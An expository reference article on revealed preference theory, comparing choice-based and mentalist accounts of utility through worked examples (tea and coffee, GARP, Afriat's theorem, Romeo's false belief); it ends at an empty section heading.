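# Revealed preference and the psychological reality of an agent's goals

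## Preference, utility and desire: what the dispute is about

Economists and decision theorists describe an agent by its preferences and, if those are orderly enough, by a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to the options the agent prefers. Revealed preference theory, a long tradition in economics, ties both notions to choice. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, traces it to a 1938 paper by Paul Samuelson, who wanted to rid economics of supposedly unobservable entities such as utility. Samuelson's successors developed tools for deriving utility functions from records of choices. Those tools leave open the philosophical question of whether a utility function derived this way describes what the agent wants or only what it does. The question applies to pigeons and language models as much as to shoppers, though the arguments were mostly developed with people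 in mind.

Suppose a host offers a guest tea or coffee, and she takes the tea. An economist writes u(tea) > u(coffee), and a friend says that she wanted tea. Whether these two statements mean the same thing depends on what u stands for. Thoma (2021) notes in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* that introductions to decision theory often present formulas like the economist's as tidier versions of remarks like the friend's.

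### Rankings and ordinal utility

The basic notion is a preference relation, which specifies for each pair of options A and B whether A is at least as good as B for the agent, in whatever sense the theory gives to "good". By this relation, the agent strictly prefers A to B if A is at least as good as B but B is not at least as good as A, and she is indifferent between them if each is at least as good as the other.

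Before ranking options, someone has to specify what the agent is choosing between (the option description). Nobody prefers tea as such to coffee as such. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* points out that a consumer may prefer drinking coffee while a merchant prefers stocking it, and that these preferences have different objects.

The standard theory requires the ranking to be complete and transitive. It is complete if, for any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other. It is transitive if A is at least as good as C whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C. When there are finitely many options, a utility function can reproduce the ranking if and only if the ranking meets both conditions. The function is called ordinal because only the order of its numbers matters. Assigning 2 to tea and 1 to coffee represents the same preference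 as assigning 1,000 to tea and −3 to coffee.

Averages of ordinal utilities are therefore meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with two coin tosses, one between options with utilities 2 and 4, and the other between options with utilities 0 and 5. The first averages 3 and the second 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 preserves the agent's ranking of all four options, but it raises the second average to 5, which reverses the comparison.

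So at this stage the economist has recorded very little. On most hearings the friend said more.

### Expected utility and a scale for the numbers

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made utility numbers more informative by letting the agent rank gambles as well as certain outcomes. Suppose that the guest prefers tea to coffee and coffee to plain hot water. The host now offers her either coffee for certain or a gamble between tea and hot water. She takes the gamble if it is certain to yield tea, and the coffee if the gamble is certain to yield hot water. At some probability in between, she is indifferent. Say that this happens when the gamble has a 70% chance of tea and a 30% chance of hot water.

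We can set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. These values are arbitrary, like the zero and hundred points on a thermometer scale. A gamble's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, so here it is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. She finds coffee and the gamble equally good, so u(B) must also be 0.7 if expected utility is to track her preferences.

Other numbers would serve equally well, but no longer just any numbers in the right order:

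| Utility function | Tea | Coffee | Hot water | Expected utility of the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 10u + 5 | 15 | 12 | 5 | 12 |
| u squared | 1 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.7 |

Multiplying the utilities by ten and adding five keeps coffee level with the gamble. If every utility u becomes au + b, with a positive, then the average of the new numbers is a times the old average, plus b, because the probabilities sum to 1. Every gamble therefore keeps its place in the ranking. These changes also preserve the ratios between gaps, so the step from coffee up to tea is always three tenths of the step from hot water up to tea. Squaring the utilities keeps the three drinks in order but breaks the tie between coffee and the gamble, so it misdescribes her preferences.

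This is real information, but it is easy to read too much into it. The scale has no natural zero, so it can't show whether the guest likes coffee or merely puts up with it. It also doesn't allow comparisons between people. Two people can agree on the ranking of some holidays, and on every gamble between them, while one loves the top destination and the other finds it the least bad of a poor selection. The 0.7 also combines two things that people ordinarily distinguish. The guest might insist on a 70% chance of tea because coffee is nearly as nice, or because she dislikes leaving her drink to chance. Lara Buchak's rival decision theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, represents attitudes to risk with a separate function, whereas expected utility theory can represent them only through u.

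The worked example assumed that the guest ranks gambles by expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern replaced that assumption with conditions on her preferences. Besides completeness and transitivity, they required continuity (if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B) and independence (if B is at least as good as A, then a gamble between B and any third option is at least as good as a gamble between A and that option at the same odds). They proved that preferences over gambles meet the four conditions if and only if they can be described as maximising the expected value of some utility function, which is unique apart from rescaling and shifting. A result of this kind is called a representation theorem. Leonard Savage and Richard Jeffrey later used theorems that also derive the probabilities from the agent's preferences, which raises the question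 of whether different pairs of beliefs and goals would fit the same choices.

The theorem derives a utility function from a preference relation, and the proof doesn't depend on what that relation consists of. The relation could come from a shopper's purchases, a committee's votes or someone's considered judgments of what is better, as long as the four conditions hold. So the theorem can't settle whether the economist and the friend are talking about the same thing, which requires an account of what the preference relation consists of.

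### What the friend's explanation claims

The friend's remark belongs to a different practice, the everyday one of explaining actions by beliefs and desires. In Thoma's example, a desire to drink coffee and a belief that the mug contains coffee together cause her to drink from the mug. They are also her reason for drinking. They make the action intelligible to other people, and she could consult them herself when deciding what to do.

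A desire, in this sense, is a state that is directed at something the agent wants and that helps move her to act. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, presents this as a functional characterisation, since it identifies desire by its role alongside belief rather than by any particular feeling. Theories differ on what else, if anything, a desire involves.

The view that the "because" in such explanations is causal was once a minority opinion. Donald Davidson defended it in a 1963 essay against what he calls a widely accepted doctrine that reasons could not cause actions. In *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson 2001), he restates the view that explanations by reasons can, and often must, invoke causal connections. The tea case shows why the causal view is attractive. The guest may like the taste of tea and also want to leave the last of the coffee for someone else. Either desire would make her choice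 sensible. If the friend says that she took tea because she likes the taste, he is claiming that this desire moved her, and he could be wrong about that even if she has both desires.

Everyday explanations of choice cite a few general desires, whereas a utility function ranks a great many specific outcomes. Thoma imagines a flatmate who sees her drink coffee one morning and tea the next, with both available each time. He can explain this by saying that she preferred the taste of coffee on the first day, but on the second she had an important meeting, wanted to stay calm, and believed tea would make her less nervous. If he models her choices with just two options, "coffee" and "tea", he has to suppose that her preferences changed overnight or that she was indifferent all along. He knows she wasn't indifferent, because on each day she would have accepted some small inconvenience to get the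 drink she chose. To keep one stable ranking, he must describe the options more finely, as tea before a meeting and so on, with further details for every other circumstance that might sway her.

Phillips-Brown (2021), in *What does decision theory have to do with wanting?*, also distinguishes wanting from preferring more directly, using everyday cases. Someone going out to dinner can want to go to the ramen shop and want to go to the pizzeria even more, so she wants something that isn't at the top of her ranking. A deeply depressed person may want nothing at all and still prefer some things to others. So u(tea) > u(coffee) does not by itself entail that the guest wanted tea, since the guest may have disliked both and disliked coffee more. Phillips-Brown still hopes to explain wanting in decision-theoretic terms, and starts by proposing that a person wants whatever is good enough, meaning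 whatever has an expected value above some threshold. This fits the cases well, but the threshold has to come from somewhere other than the guest's ranking of the drinks, since adding five to every number on the scale changes none of the guest's preferences among them.

### Evidence of preferences, or all there is to them

"Revealed preference" covers two claims that are worth prying apart. One is that choices are evidence of what people prefer. Hardly anyone denies this, although the evidence needs help from assumptions about belief. Beck, adapting a case of Thoma's, describes Sam, who eats a whole spoonful of wasabi because she takes it for avocado cream. An observer who inferred a liking for wasabi would make bad predictions about Sam's next meal. (There is a much stronger evidential claim, that choices are the only evidence economists should use. It would rule out verbal reports and brain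 data, and people do contest it.)

The other claim is about what preferences are. On the choice-based view, having a preference or a utility is only choosing, or being disposed to choose, in a certain pattern. A single choice is still evidence of the preference because it is part of that pattern. Mentalism holds that preferences are real mental states that help to cause choices and are not reducible to them, so a choice is evidence of a preference because it is one of its effects. Dietrich and List (2012) defend mentalism in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* and compare such states to electrons, which physicists also know by their effects. The dispute is over what preferences are, and one can reject the choice-based view while still treating choices as excellent evidence.

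Its current defenders hold a fairly modest version. Clarke, in *Preferences and Positivist Methodology in Economics*, argues that preference assignments in economics are shorthand descriptions of choices, and that accepting this doesn't commit anyone to the more dubious positivist doctrines once associated with it. It also doesn't require denying that people have minds. In Beck's example, an economist who holds this view can tell a waiter that she prefers red wine to white and be describing her own mental state, provided she remembers that her professional use of the word is different. If she is right about that use, the economist and the friend at the tea table said different things, and both may well be true. For a mentalist, the formula does describe the guest's mind, even if "preferred" doesn't mean quite the same as "wanted".

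According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, most philosophers and decision theorists side with mentalism and take preference to be a kind of judgment that explains choice. Thoma does not, and Beck's paper is partly a reply to her. The disagreement is substantive because the reading of preference affects which assumptions are plausible. One such assumption is completeness, which says that a person can rank all the options. Anyone who has to choose has a complete ranking of what is on offer if preferring is choosing, but the ranking may have gaps if preferring is judging. It is far from obvious that a person must have a view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty. The reading also affects whether preferences explain choices. "She took tea because she preferred it" cites a cause if the mentalist is right, but on the choice-based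 view it comes close to repeating that she took tea.

### Four working tests

Asking whether a utility function u matches an agent's psychology requires some idea of what a match would look like. The four tests below are this reference's own working standard, and no one cited above proposes them as a set. They apply to the claim that the agent really has a certain goal. An economist who uses u only to summarise and predict choices makes no such claim, so that use is unaffected if u fails the tests. A utility function can also meet the tests to a greater or lesser degree.

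1. The goal helps to cause the choice. If the guest took tea in order to stay calm, then her wanting to stay calm made a difference, and without it (other things equal) she would have been more likely to take the coffee. A goal that an observer can merely read into her behaviour doesn't meet this standard.

2. The evidence favours the goal over its rivals. *Private and Public Preferences* (1990) gives a political example: *Private and Public Preferences* (1990) concedes that a person who joins a riot against the government reveals that he would rather riot than not, but denies that he must want a change of government. He may just think it dangerous to stay on the sidelines. One choice of tea is likewise compatible with a taste for tea, a wish to stay calm and an attempt to impress a tea drinker across the table.

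3. The goal carries over to new situations. Economists already do something like this when they fit a utility function to choices from some sets of options and use it to predict choices from others. If the guest wanted calm, she should pass up strong black tea for something without caffeine, and go back to coffee once the meeting is cancelled. Success here counts for something, but a good summary of behaviour might also manage it without corresponding to any state of hers, which is why this test can't stand alone.

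4. The goal fits what observers know of the agent's inner workings. This asks for less than it may seem to. Functionalists, who identify a mental state by its causal role and not by what it is made of, need no particular mechanism for a desire, and the test doesn't impose one. It does rule out stories that conflict with the known mechanism. If it turned out that the guest reaches for whichever cup is nearer, out of habit and without registering what is in it, the story about her nerves would be in trouble however well it fitted her choices.

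## Utility as a summary of choices

Economists want a theory of demand to predict how a buyer's purchases change when prices or her income change. In the early 1930s, they usually derived these predictions from assumptions about her satisfaction. They assumed that she buys the most satisfying bundle of goods she can afford, and that the more she has of one good, the less of another she would give up for an extra unit of it. John Hicks and Roy Allen showed that economists needed only her ranking of bundles, not the amount of satisfaction each gave her. But economists could observe that ranking only through the purchases it was supposed to predict.

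In 1938 Samuelson proposed skipping this step and looking for a condition on the purchases themselves. Ten years later he wrote that consumer theory could rest on "operationally meaningful foundations". Clarke thinks the phrase echoes Percy Bridgman, a physicist who insisted in 1927 on conclusive observations that presuppose no theory. Hardly any science meets that standard, and the case for Samuelson's condition doesn't depend on meeting it.

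### Consistent purchases

Economists now call the condition the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this axiom, if a buyer takes bundle A when she could have afforded a different bundle B, she never takes B when she could have afforded A.

A hypothetical buyer buys two goods, tea and coffee. The pair (2, 4) means two packets of tea and four of coffee, and prices follow the same order.

| Prices | Bundle bought | What she paid | Cost of the other bundle |
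|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (2, 4) | 10 | 8 |
| (2, 1) | (4, 2) | 10 | 8 |

On each trip she could have had the other bundle and kept 2 in her pocket. So she reveals a preference for (2, 4) over (4, 2) on the first trip and the reverse on the second, and the axiom fails. (She is buying more of whichever good is dearer.)

Suppose instead that she buys (4, 2) at the first prices and (2, 4) at the second. She pays 8 each time, and the other bundle would have cost 10, so the two purchases no longer conflict. Both fit a simple utility function, the number of packets of tea multiplied by the number of packets of coffee. With 8 to spend at prices (1, 2), no affordable bundle has a higher product than 4 × 2.

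The weak axiom compares purchases two at a time, and with three or more goods a buyer can satisfy it while going round in a circle. Here is a case with fruit, where she spends 4 every day:

| Day | Prices of apple, banana, cherries | She buys | She could have had | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | apple and cherries (4) | apple and banana (3) | banana and cherries (5) |
| 2 | 3, 1, 2 | apple and banana (4) | banana and cherries (3) | apple and cherries (5) |
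| 3 | 2, 3, 1 | banana and cherries (4) | apple and cherries (3) | apple and banana (5) |

The choices on any two of these days are consistent, but no ranking of the three pairs fits the choices on all of them. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker proposed a strong axiom that rules out such cases by forbidding circles of any length. He showed that the axiom yields every restriction on demand that economists had previously derived from utility.

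Samuelson thought the equivalence between revealed preference theory and utility theory vindicated his approach. Stanley Wong later judged revealed preference theory a failed research programme, because Samuelson had proposed it as an alternative to utility theory and the two were equivalent.

Both reactions make sense, depending on what one took utility to be and what one expected from Samuelson. Houthakker had shown that demand theory could do without a hypothesis about satisfaction, but Samuelson hadn't produced any new predictions about demand.

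### Afriat's theorem and the efficiency index

Houthakker's result concerns what a buyer would do at every combination of prices and income, and nobody has that much data. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases. In 1982 Hal Varian restated the condition for doing this as the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which a researcher can check directly.

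A buyer directly reveals a preference for bundle A over bundle B if she buys A when B costs no more. She reveals it indirectly if a chain of such comparisons leads from A to B. GARP requires that if she has revealed a preference for A over B, directly or indirectly, she never buys B when A costs strictly less. Unlike the strong axiom, GARP allows her to buy different bundles from the same budget if she is indifferent between them.

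By Afriat's theorem, the following conditions are equivalent for any finite list of purchases:

- The purchases satisfy GARP.
- There are numbers u(s) and λ(s) for each purchase s, with λ(s) positive, such that for every pair of purchases s and t, u(t) ≤ u(s) + λ(s) × (cost of bundle t at the prices of s − cost of bundle s at those prices).
- Some continuous, concave utility function that increases with the quantities of the goods gives each purchase at least as high a utility as any other bundle that cost no more at the time.

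Here u(s) is the utility of the bundle bought on trip s, and λ(s) is roughly what an extra unit of money was worth to the buyer on that trip. For the original tea and coffee purchases, the inequalities require u(2) ≤ u(1) − 2λ(1) and u(1) ≤ u(2) − 2λ(2). Each utility would have to be lower than the other, so no solution exists. After the swap, the minus signs become plus signs, and setting both utilities to 0 and both λs to 1 satisfies the inequalities.

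Afriat's construction then gives a utility function for the swapped purchases: the smaller of (tea + 2 × coffee − 8) and (2 × tea + coffee − 8). This function ranks some bundles differently from the product of tea and coffee. For example, it ranks (6, 1.2) above (4, 2), while the product ranks (4, 2) higher. If a record of choices is consistent, at least one utility function fits it, and usually more than one does.

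Utility must also be required to increase with quantity, because otherwise a function that gives every bundle the same number would fit any set of purchases.

Afriat later proposed a measure of how badly a record fails. It takes a number e between 0 and 1 and counts a purchase as revealing a preference over another bundle only if that bundle cost no more than e times what the buyer paid. The efficiency index is the highest e at which the conflicts disappear. In the original example, she paid 10 when the alternative cost 8, so the conflict remains as long as 10e is greater than 8, and the index is 0.8. Loosely, she wasted up to a fifth of her money. For the fruit buyer, the index is 0.75.

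Crawford points out that when data pass these tests, it is hard to tell whether the theory has succeeded or almost any data would have passed. The tea and coffee case shows how large the problem can be. Suppose a buyer has 10 to spend at each of the two sets of prices and picks a point on each budget line at random. She breaks the weak axiom only if each choice falls on the third of its budget line that she could also afford at the other prices. The chance of this is one in nine, so eight in nine random buyers look consistent. Crawford's remedy uses Reinhard Selten's measure of predictive success, in which fitting the data counts for less when most possible data would have fitted.

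### Mindless economics

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer combatively defended the choice-based view in "The Case for Mindless Economics" (2008). They write that "utility maximization" and "choice" are synonymous in the standard approach. They were responding to neuroeconomics, which uses evidence about the brain to study economic decisions, and to some behavioural economists' claims about psychology's importance to economics.

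Dietrich and List separate several claims in Gul and Pesendorfer's essay. One is that economists should test their theories only against evidence about choices. Another is that an economic theory's content consists entirely of what it implies about choices, so two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. A third is that economists should build theories by representing choices, ideally as the maximisation of some function.

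In *The Idea of Neuroeconomics*, a set of slides for a talk, Pesendorfer uses risk aversion to show why psychology is no objection to a theory that treats utility as a summary of choices. Some neuroeconomists trace much risk-averse behaviour to fear, and fear to the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain. A finance textbook defines a risk-averse person as one whose utility function for wealth is concave, so that each extra pound adds less utility than the one before. Such a person takes £50 for certain over an even chance of £100 or nothing. The textbook makes no claim about the amygdala, so a discovery about that part of the brain can't refute it.

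This part of the argument is sound as far as it goes. An Econlib (2006) post on the essay compares the mistake to citing a study of cats against a theorem about prime numbers. It also complains that Gul and Pesendorfer come close to separating the fields by definition, which is the weak spot in the argument. If a finding about fear changes what an economist should expect people to choose, it bears on economics. Gul and Pesendorfer answer that if two models predict different choices, economists can use choices to decide between them, and if the predictions are the same, economists have nothing to decide. This answer works only for someone who cares only about choices and can collect the ones that matter. Dietrich and List reject the restriction to choices.

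Pesendorfer's slides apply the claim about content to Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin's model, in which people judge outcomes against a reference point and feel losses from it. Pesendorfer takes the reference point to be whatever the person ends up choosing, so she can choose an option if nothing else on offer looks better to her when that option is her reference point. He then presents a proof that the choices this model allows are exactly those that some complete preference relation allows, whether or not it is transitive. As an account of which options people pick from which menus, the theory of loss therefore amounts to dropping the requirement that preferences be transitive.

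Pesendorfer expects Kőszegi and Rabin to consider this proof irrelevant, since they take the feeling of losing a mug to be a real experience. Both sides can accept the proof, but they disagree about whether a theory that describes the feeling correctly is right about something that an intransitive relation alone leaves out.

Economists can still get ideas from psychology. Noahpinion's *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015) notes that Gul and Pesendorfer accept that psychological research can be useful. Their example of good practice is David Kreps's work on the wish to keep options open. Someone who might win a lottery may want to be free to buy an expensive car if she wins and nothing if she loses, so she prefers having both options to being committed to either. Kreps started from this psychological observation, expressed it as choices people would make between sets of options,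 and worked out which utility functions would represent those choices.

### Preferences as shorthand

Clarke's shorthand view keeps Gul and Pesendorfer's account of what utility claims mean but drops their restriction on what counts as evidence. He also doubts that anyone can observe choices without relying on some theory.

Clarke's example is Eve, who would choose lobster from any menu that includes it, and steak over salad when there is no lobster. An economist who writes that Eve weakly prefers lobster to steak is claiming only that in some circumstance she would choose lobster with steak on the menu. Eve will never see many of the relevant menus, so the preference is a pattern across possible choices, not just past ones. Clarke compares the economist to a physicist who uses an equation for a frictionless slope without believing that the slope has no friction. But he points out that the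 physicist believes friction is negligible, whereas the economist needn't believe that Eve's psychology is. Talking about preferences just saves the economist from listing all the menus.

If utility is a summary of choices, a finding about how someone decides counts against a utility claim only when it implies different choices. Suppose a psychologist discovers that Eve follows a simple rule, "seafood first, then meat", and never compares the dishes. The economist's claim still holds, because the rule leads to the same choices. If the psychologist discovers instead that Eve orders whatever is listed first on the menu, the claim is in doubt, because on some menus she would choose steak over lobster.

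The phrase "would choose" covers too many circumstances. A bout of food poisoning might put Eve off lobster for good, and what she would order after that has no bearing on what she prefers now. Clarke therefore excludes circumstances in which her ordinary, common-sense preferences would be different. He acknowledges that this prevents his definition from reducing preference to behaviour. He can accept this because he doesn't deny that people have ordinary preferences, but it is a problem for anyone who hopes to pick out the right pattern of choices without referring to the mind.

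### One pattern, many causes

Thoma offers what is probably the best modern reason for the choice-based view, which is that people choose in many different ways. They act from habit, on impulse, out of obligation or after long deliberation, and sometimes they work out how to get the most of something they value. She cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who lists motives including cravings, self-esteem and social pressure, and consumer research showing that people use different strategies in different situations. Psychologists agree that there are several such processes but disagree about how they work.

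Three guests might always choose tea over coffee for different reasons. One has done so out of habit since childhood, another finds the smell of tea irresistible, and a third has promised her doctor to avoid coffee. If their choices follow the same pattern, the same utility function describes all three. An economist who wants to know how much tea to order has no reason to find out why each guest chooses it, and would take a needless risk by building one of these reasons into the model.

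The view does need the guests to respond consistently to what they believe or notice about their options. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts this much psychology in describing the options but still treats preference itself as a matter of choice.

How far this counts against mentalism depends on the kind of mentalism. Someone who thinks preferences are considered judgments has to leave out the habitual tea drinker, or credit her with a judgment she may never have made. A functionalist has less difficulty with her, since a state can play the right causal role however it came about. Thoma anticipates this reply and argues that the preferences in economists' models don't play the role of ordinary desires.

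### Rats and pigeons on a budget

Animal experiments show the appeal of such a theory, because economists can study an animal's choices without first settling what goes on in its mind. The economists John Kagel and Raymond Battalio and the psychologist Leonard Green collected a long series of experiments on rats and pigeons in *Economic Choice Theory* (1995). In some of the best-known experiments, a rat had two levers, one for root beer and one for Tom Collins mix (the cocktail without the gin). A fixed number of presses served as its income, and the amount of drink per press set the price. The experimenters then raised the price of one drink, lowered the price of the other, and adjusted the number of presses so that the rat could still get its old combination.

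That adjustment turns the experiment into a test of the weak axiom. Since the rat can still obtain the old combination, taking a new one reveals a preference for the new one. To be consistent, the new combination must be one the rat couldn't have obtained before, which means it has more of the drink that has become easier to get. The rats did shift towards that drink. They were much less willing to substitute between food and water, as expected, since an animal needs both.

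The experimenters treated pigeons' pecking as work and food as wages. When they gave less food per peck but made up the loss with free food, the birds generally pecked less. Standard theory predicts that human workers would also work less if their wages were cut and the lost income replaced.

The direction of these shifts is weak evidence of a stable ranking. A rat that pressed both levers equally often, whatever came out, would also drink more of the drink that now comes in larger amounts per press. Gary Becker made a similar point about human shoppers in 1962. Consistency across many different budgets is better evidence, though animals, like people, aren't perfectly consistent. Thoma mentions a review by Tobias Kalenscher and Marijn van Wingerden, who found that animals and people tend to violate standard decision theory in similar circumstances.

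An essay on the Oxford University Press blog (2025) imagines people in the rat's place. If a captor offered them root beer or Tom Collins mix for pressing a lever, an observer from Mars would see them behave just like the rat. The essay argues from this that economics should not rest on utility alone, because utility leaves out the fact that people act for purposes. Gul and Pesendorfer could agree about what the Martian would see, but they would add that a theory of choices was never meant to record whether the chooser acts for a purpose.

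### What "because she preferred it" can still mean

Treating utility as a summary of choices leaves their causes open, so "she chose it because she preferred it" doesn't name a mental cause. Vredenburgh (2019), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, distinguishes two complaints about this kind of explanation. One is that it is circular. The other is that it isn't causal, and a science should give causal explanations where it can.

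Thoma replies that explanations can also work by unification, which means showing that many separate facts fit a single pattern. The economist Ian Little defended the same idea in 1949 with the example of a map of England. Cartographers draw the map from the terrain alone, he wrote, yet it does explain the terrain. Thoma calls this a thin kind of explanation, which seems right. A walker can learn from a map that the path ahead climbs and how the slope fits into a longer ridge, but not what raised the hill.

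An economist can still say that the buyer took less coffee because its price went up, and mean that the price caused the change. The utility function describes how she responds to the price. But the function alone doesn't identify a cause inside the buyer, so a utility function understood in this way isn't meant to pass the first working test above, that the goal helps to cause the choice.

Prediction is much less affected, because the economist can predict choices without choosing a particular utility function. If tea and coffee both cost 1 next week and the buyer who made the consistent purchases has 6 to spend, she can afford either of her earlier bundles exactly. Choosing (5, 1) over (4, 2) would then be inconsistent, because on the first trip she paid 8 for (4, 2) when (5, 1) cost only 7. Similar reasoning rules out every other bundle with fewer than two packets of either good. From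 two receipts, the economist can therefore predict that she will buy between two and four packets of each good if she spends all her money and stays consistent.

Choices involving new goods are harder to predict from past choices. Suppose the host from the earlier example offers decaffeinated coffee for the first time. The economist can't use the guest's past choices between tea and ordinary coffee to predict whether she will take it without first redescribing the drinks by features such as taste and caffeine. The friend who knows that the guest wants to stay calm already has a reason to expect her to try the decaf.

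## Preference as a mental state

The friend expects the guest to try the decaf because he thinks her earlier choices had a cause that still affects what she chooses. Mentalists want decision theory to make claims of this kind, though they disagree about what sort of mental state a preference is.

Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, argued that economists should give up the notion of revealed preference because it is unclear. He thought its defenders had a legitimate worry about how to test economic theories but wrongly concluded from it that economists must not refer to subjective states. In his 2012 book *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare*, he defends a different account, on which a preference is a total comparative evaluation. A guest prefers tea to coffee if she judges tea to be the better option given everything she considers relevant, including her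 nerves and her promises as well as the taste. He thinks economists already use the word this way, however they define it.

To have complete preferences, a tea drinker would need to have compared every pair of options she might face. Thoma notes that Hausman himself calls this a "remarkable intellectual achievement".

Dietrich and List, who are functionalists, hold that beliefs represent the world to an agent and preferences motivate her actions. They think a state that plays one of these roles is at least a good candidate for being a mental state, even if the agent hasn't reflected on it and can't report it. Their argument that such states are real goes roughly as follows. Every serious theory of economic choice contains something that plays the part of preferences, such as a ranking or a utility function. In other sciences, when the best theory requires some entity, scientists provisionally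 accept that it exists unless they have reason to doubt the theory. That is why physicists believe in quarks. Economics is a normal science, so economists should treat preferences the same way.

Hausman thinks we don't need to argue that preferences are real, since beliefs and desires are already part of common-sense reality, like tables and chairs. Dietrich and List reply that this wouldn't satisfy a sceptic. The sceptics they have in mind accept talk of desires in everyday life and object only to including them in economic theory.

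The argument has a gap, though, in the phrase "plays the part of preferences". In an economic model, that part is formal. The relation ranks the options, and the agent takes the highest-ranked one available. A relation can play this part without having the causal role of motivating someone. Clarke could accept that something real corresponds to Eve's ranking of lobster over steak, and add that it is the pattern in what she would order. Dietrich and List come close to conceding this for the simplest case, where choices are perfectly orderly and involve no risk, so that exactly one ranking fits them. Dietrich and List allow that one might then regard the ranking's status as mainly a question for metaphysicians. They think its status starts to matter in practice when choices are less tidy.

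### Four mistakes about evidence and theory

Dietrich and List argue that Gul and Pesendorfer's case for leaving the mind out of economics rests on four mistakes. One is treating the evidence available to a science as fixed. The Higgs boson was once purely theoretical, and microscopes have repeatedly made new things observable. Economists likewise have no principled reason to ignore what people say, or how their bodies and brains respond. John Harsanyi observed in 1955 that other people's choices and their expressions of satisfaction or dissatisfaction are our two indicators of how much they get out of a situation.

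Another mistake is to confuse the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists dig up pots, but their theories are about how people lived. Similarly, an economist who looked only at choices could have a theory about the mind. This seems to be the most damaging of the four criticisms, because Gul and Pesendorfer's argument has to infer what utility statements mean from a claim about evidence, and that doesn't follow.

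Gul and Pesendorfer would also be mistaken if they inferred that mental states don't exist because nobody can observe them. Nobody can see an electron either, only the trail it leaves in a cloud chamber. A mentalist can accept Occam's razor, the principle that scientists shouldn't postulate entities they don't need, because she thinks that explaining choices requires mental states. Dietrich and List present the inference from unobservability as one way someone might arrive at Gul and Pesendorfer's position, but it isn't clear that the two make it themselves.

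The last of the four is to insist that economists must represent people as maximising something. Kant thought that space had to be Euclidean, and physicists later found that it isn't. Similarly, people may turn out not to maximise. They may settle for the first option that is good enough, as Herbert Simon suggested, or use the quick rules of thumb that Gerd Gigerenzer studies. Criticising Gul and Pesendorfer on this point is fair, but it has little to do with mentalism, because whether people maximise is a separate question from whether preferences are mental states or patterns of choice.

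Economists can still define their subject as the study of choices and leave everything else to psychologists. Dietrich and List call this definition ad hoc but not incoherent. None of the four criticisms applies to Clarke's shorthand view, which allows any kind of evidence.

### The mind without the brain

Gul and Pesendorfer were right to resist neuroeconomists who hoped to replace decision theory with brain science, and Dietrich and List agree with them on this point. Even if the physical facts about a person settle all the facts about her mind, the best explanation of what she does need not be a physical one.

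Their example against this inference is a cat that turns up in the kitchen while its owner is preparing food. To explain this, one could try to trace the effects of the smell through the cat's nervous system to its leg muscles, or one could say that the cat wants to eat and believes there is food in the kitchen. The second explanation is shorter and much easier to adapt. If the owner lets the cat smell food in the living room, anyone can predict where it will go next, whereas the neural explanation would need reworking from the start. In the 1970s, Jerry Fodor and Hilary Putnam gave a general reason to expect this. Physical states of the brain correspond to psychological states in such complicated ways that useful generalisations about beliefs and desires needn't translate into useful generalisations about neurons.

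Pesendorfer's point about the amygdala doesn't show that economists should ignore fear. He and Gul argued well for keeping economics separate from neuroscience, but they took this as an argument for keeping the mind out of economics. A mentalist can accept the separation and still use a brain scan to help decide between two psychological explanations that fit the same choices.

### Romeo's options

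A more direct objection to the choice-based view is that people often choose on the basis of false beliefs. In Hausman's example, Romeo finds Juliet drugged, thinks she is dead, and kills himself. She would have woken up if he had waited, so his actual options were death and life with Juliet, and he chose death. If preferring is just choosing, he preferred death to life with Juliet, which is plainly wrong. As with Sam's wasabi, the choice alone doesn't show what he preferred, because it also depended on what he believed.

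Hausman thinks game theory makes the problem especially clear. A player ranks the outcomes of a game, but she can't choose an outcome by herself. She chooses a move, and the best move depends on what she expects the others to do. Beck borrows an example from Francesco Guala in which Tony and Vince both give nothing towards a neighbourhood Christmas fair. Tony would like the fair to take place but doesn't expect anyone else to contribute. Vince hates Christmas fairs. They make the same choice although they rank a successful fair differently.

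Thoma's reply is to describe the options as the agent sees them. In her defence of revealed preference theory, she proposes two conditions on an option description:

- It should be consistent with what the agent believes about her actions and their consequences, as long as those beliefs are consistent with each other.
- It should include any feature the agent perceives that affects her choices, in the sense that in some situation she would choose differently depending on whether she believed the feature was present.

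Romeo believed that he could either die or go on living without Juliet. Described this way, his choice shows that he preferred death to life without her, but not how he ranked life with her, which he didn't know was possible. He would have chosen to live if he had believed that she was about to wake, and on the choice-based view, this is what it means to prefer life with Juliet to death. Tony and Vince also differ in what they would choose if their beliefs were different, because Tony would contribute if he expected the others to, and Vince wouldn't.

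I think this answers the objection from Romeo's case, but it comes at a price.

The economist now has to know what people believe, and can't learn this from choices alone. Romeo's suicide is good evidence that he thought Juliet was dead, but only because we assume that he would rather have lived with her. To infer beliefs from choices, we first need to know something about preferences, and vice versa. Thoma accepts this and calls her position a limited mentalism. It gives up Samuelson's hope of doing without unobservable states, but still lets economists avoid taking a position on what motivates people, which is what she values in the choice-based view.

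Beck doubts that Thoma's economist can describe a person's options without collecting facts about her motives. If a feature belongs in the description whenever it changes the person's choice, the obvious explanation is that she cares about it. Beck is right that both methods pick out the same features, but an economist can apply Thoma's condition without knowing why a feature matters. He can tell the guest that her meeting is off and see whether she switches to coffee. She might switch because she no longer needs to stay calm or because she no longer needs to impress a boss who drinks tea, but he will describe her options the same way in either case. The argument from belief therefore shows that preference can't be defined without any psychology, but it doesn't refute the view that preference is choice between options as the agent sees them.

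### Commitment and the last apple

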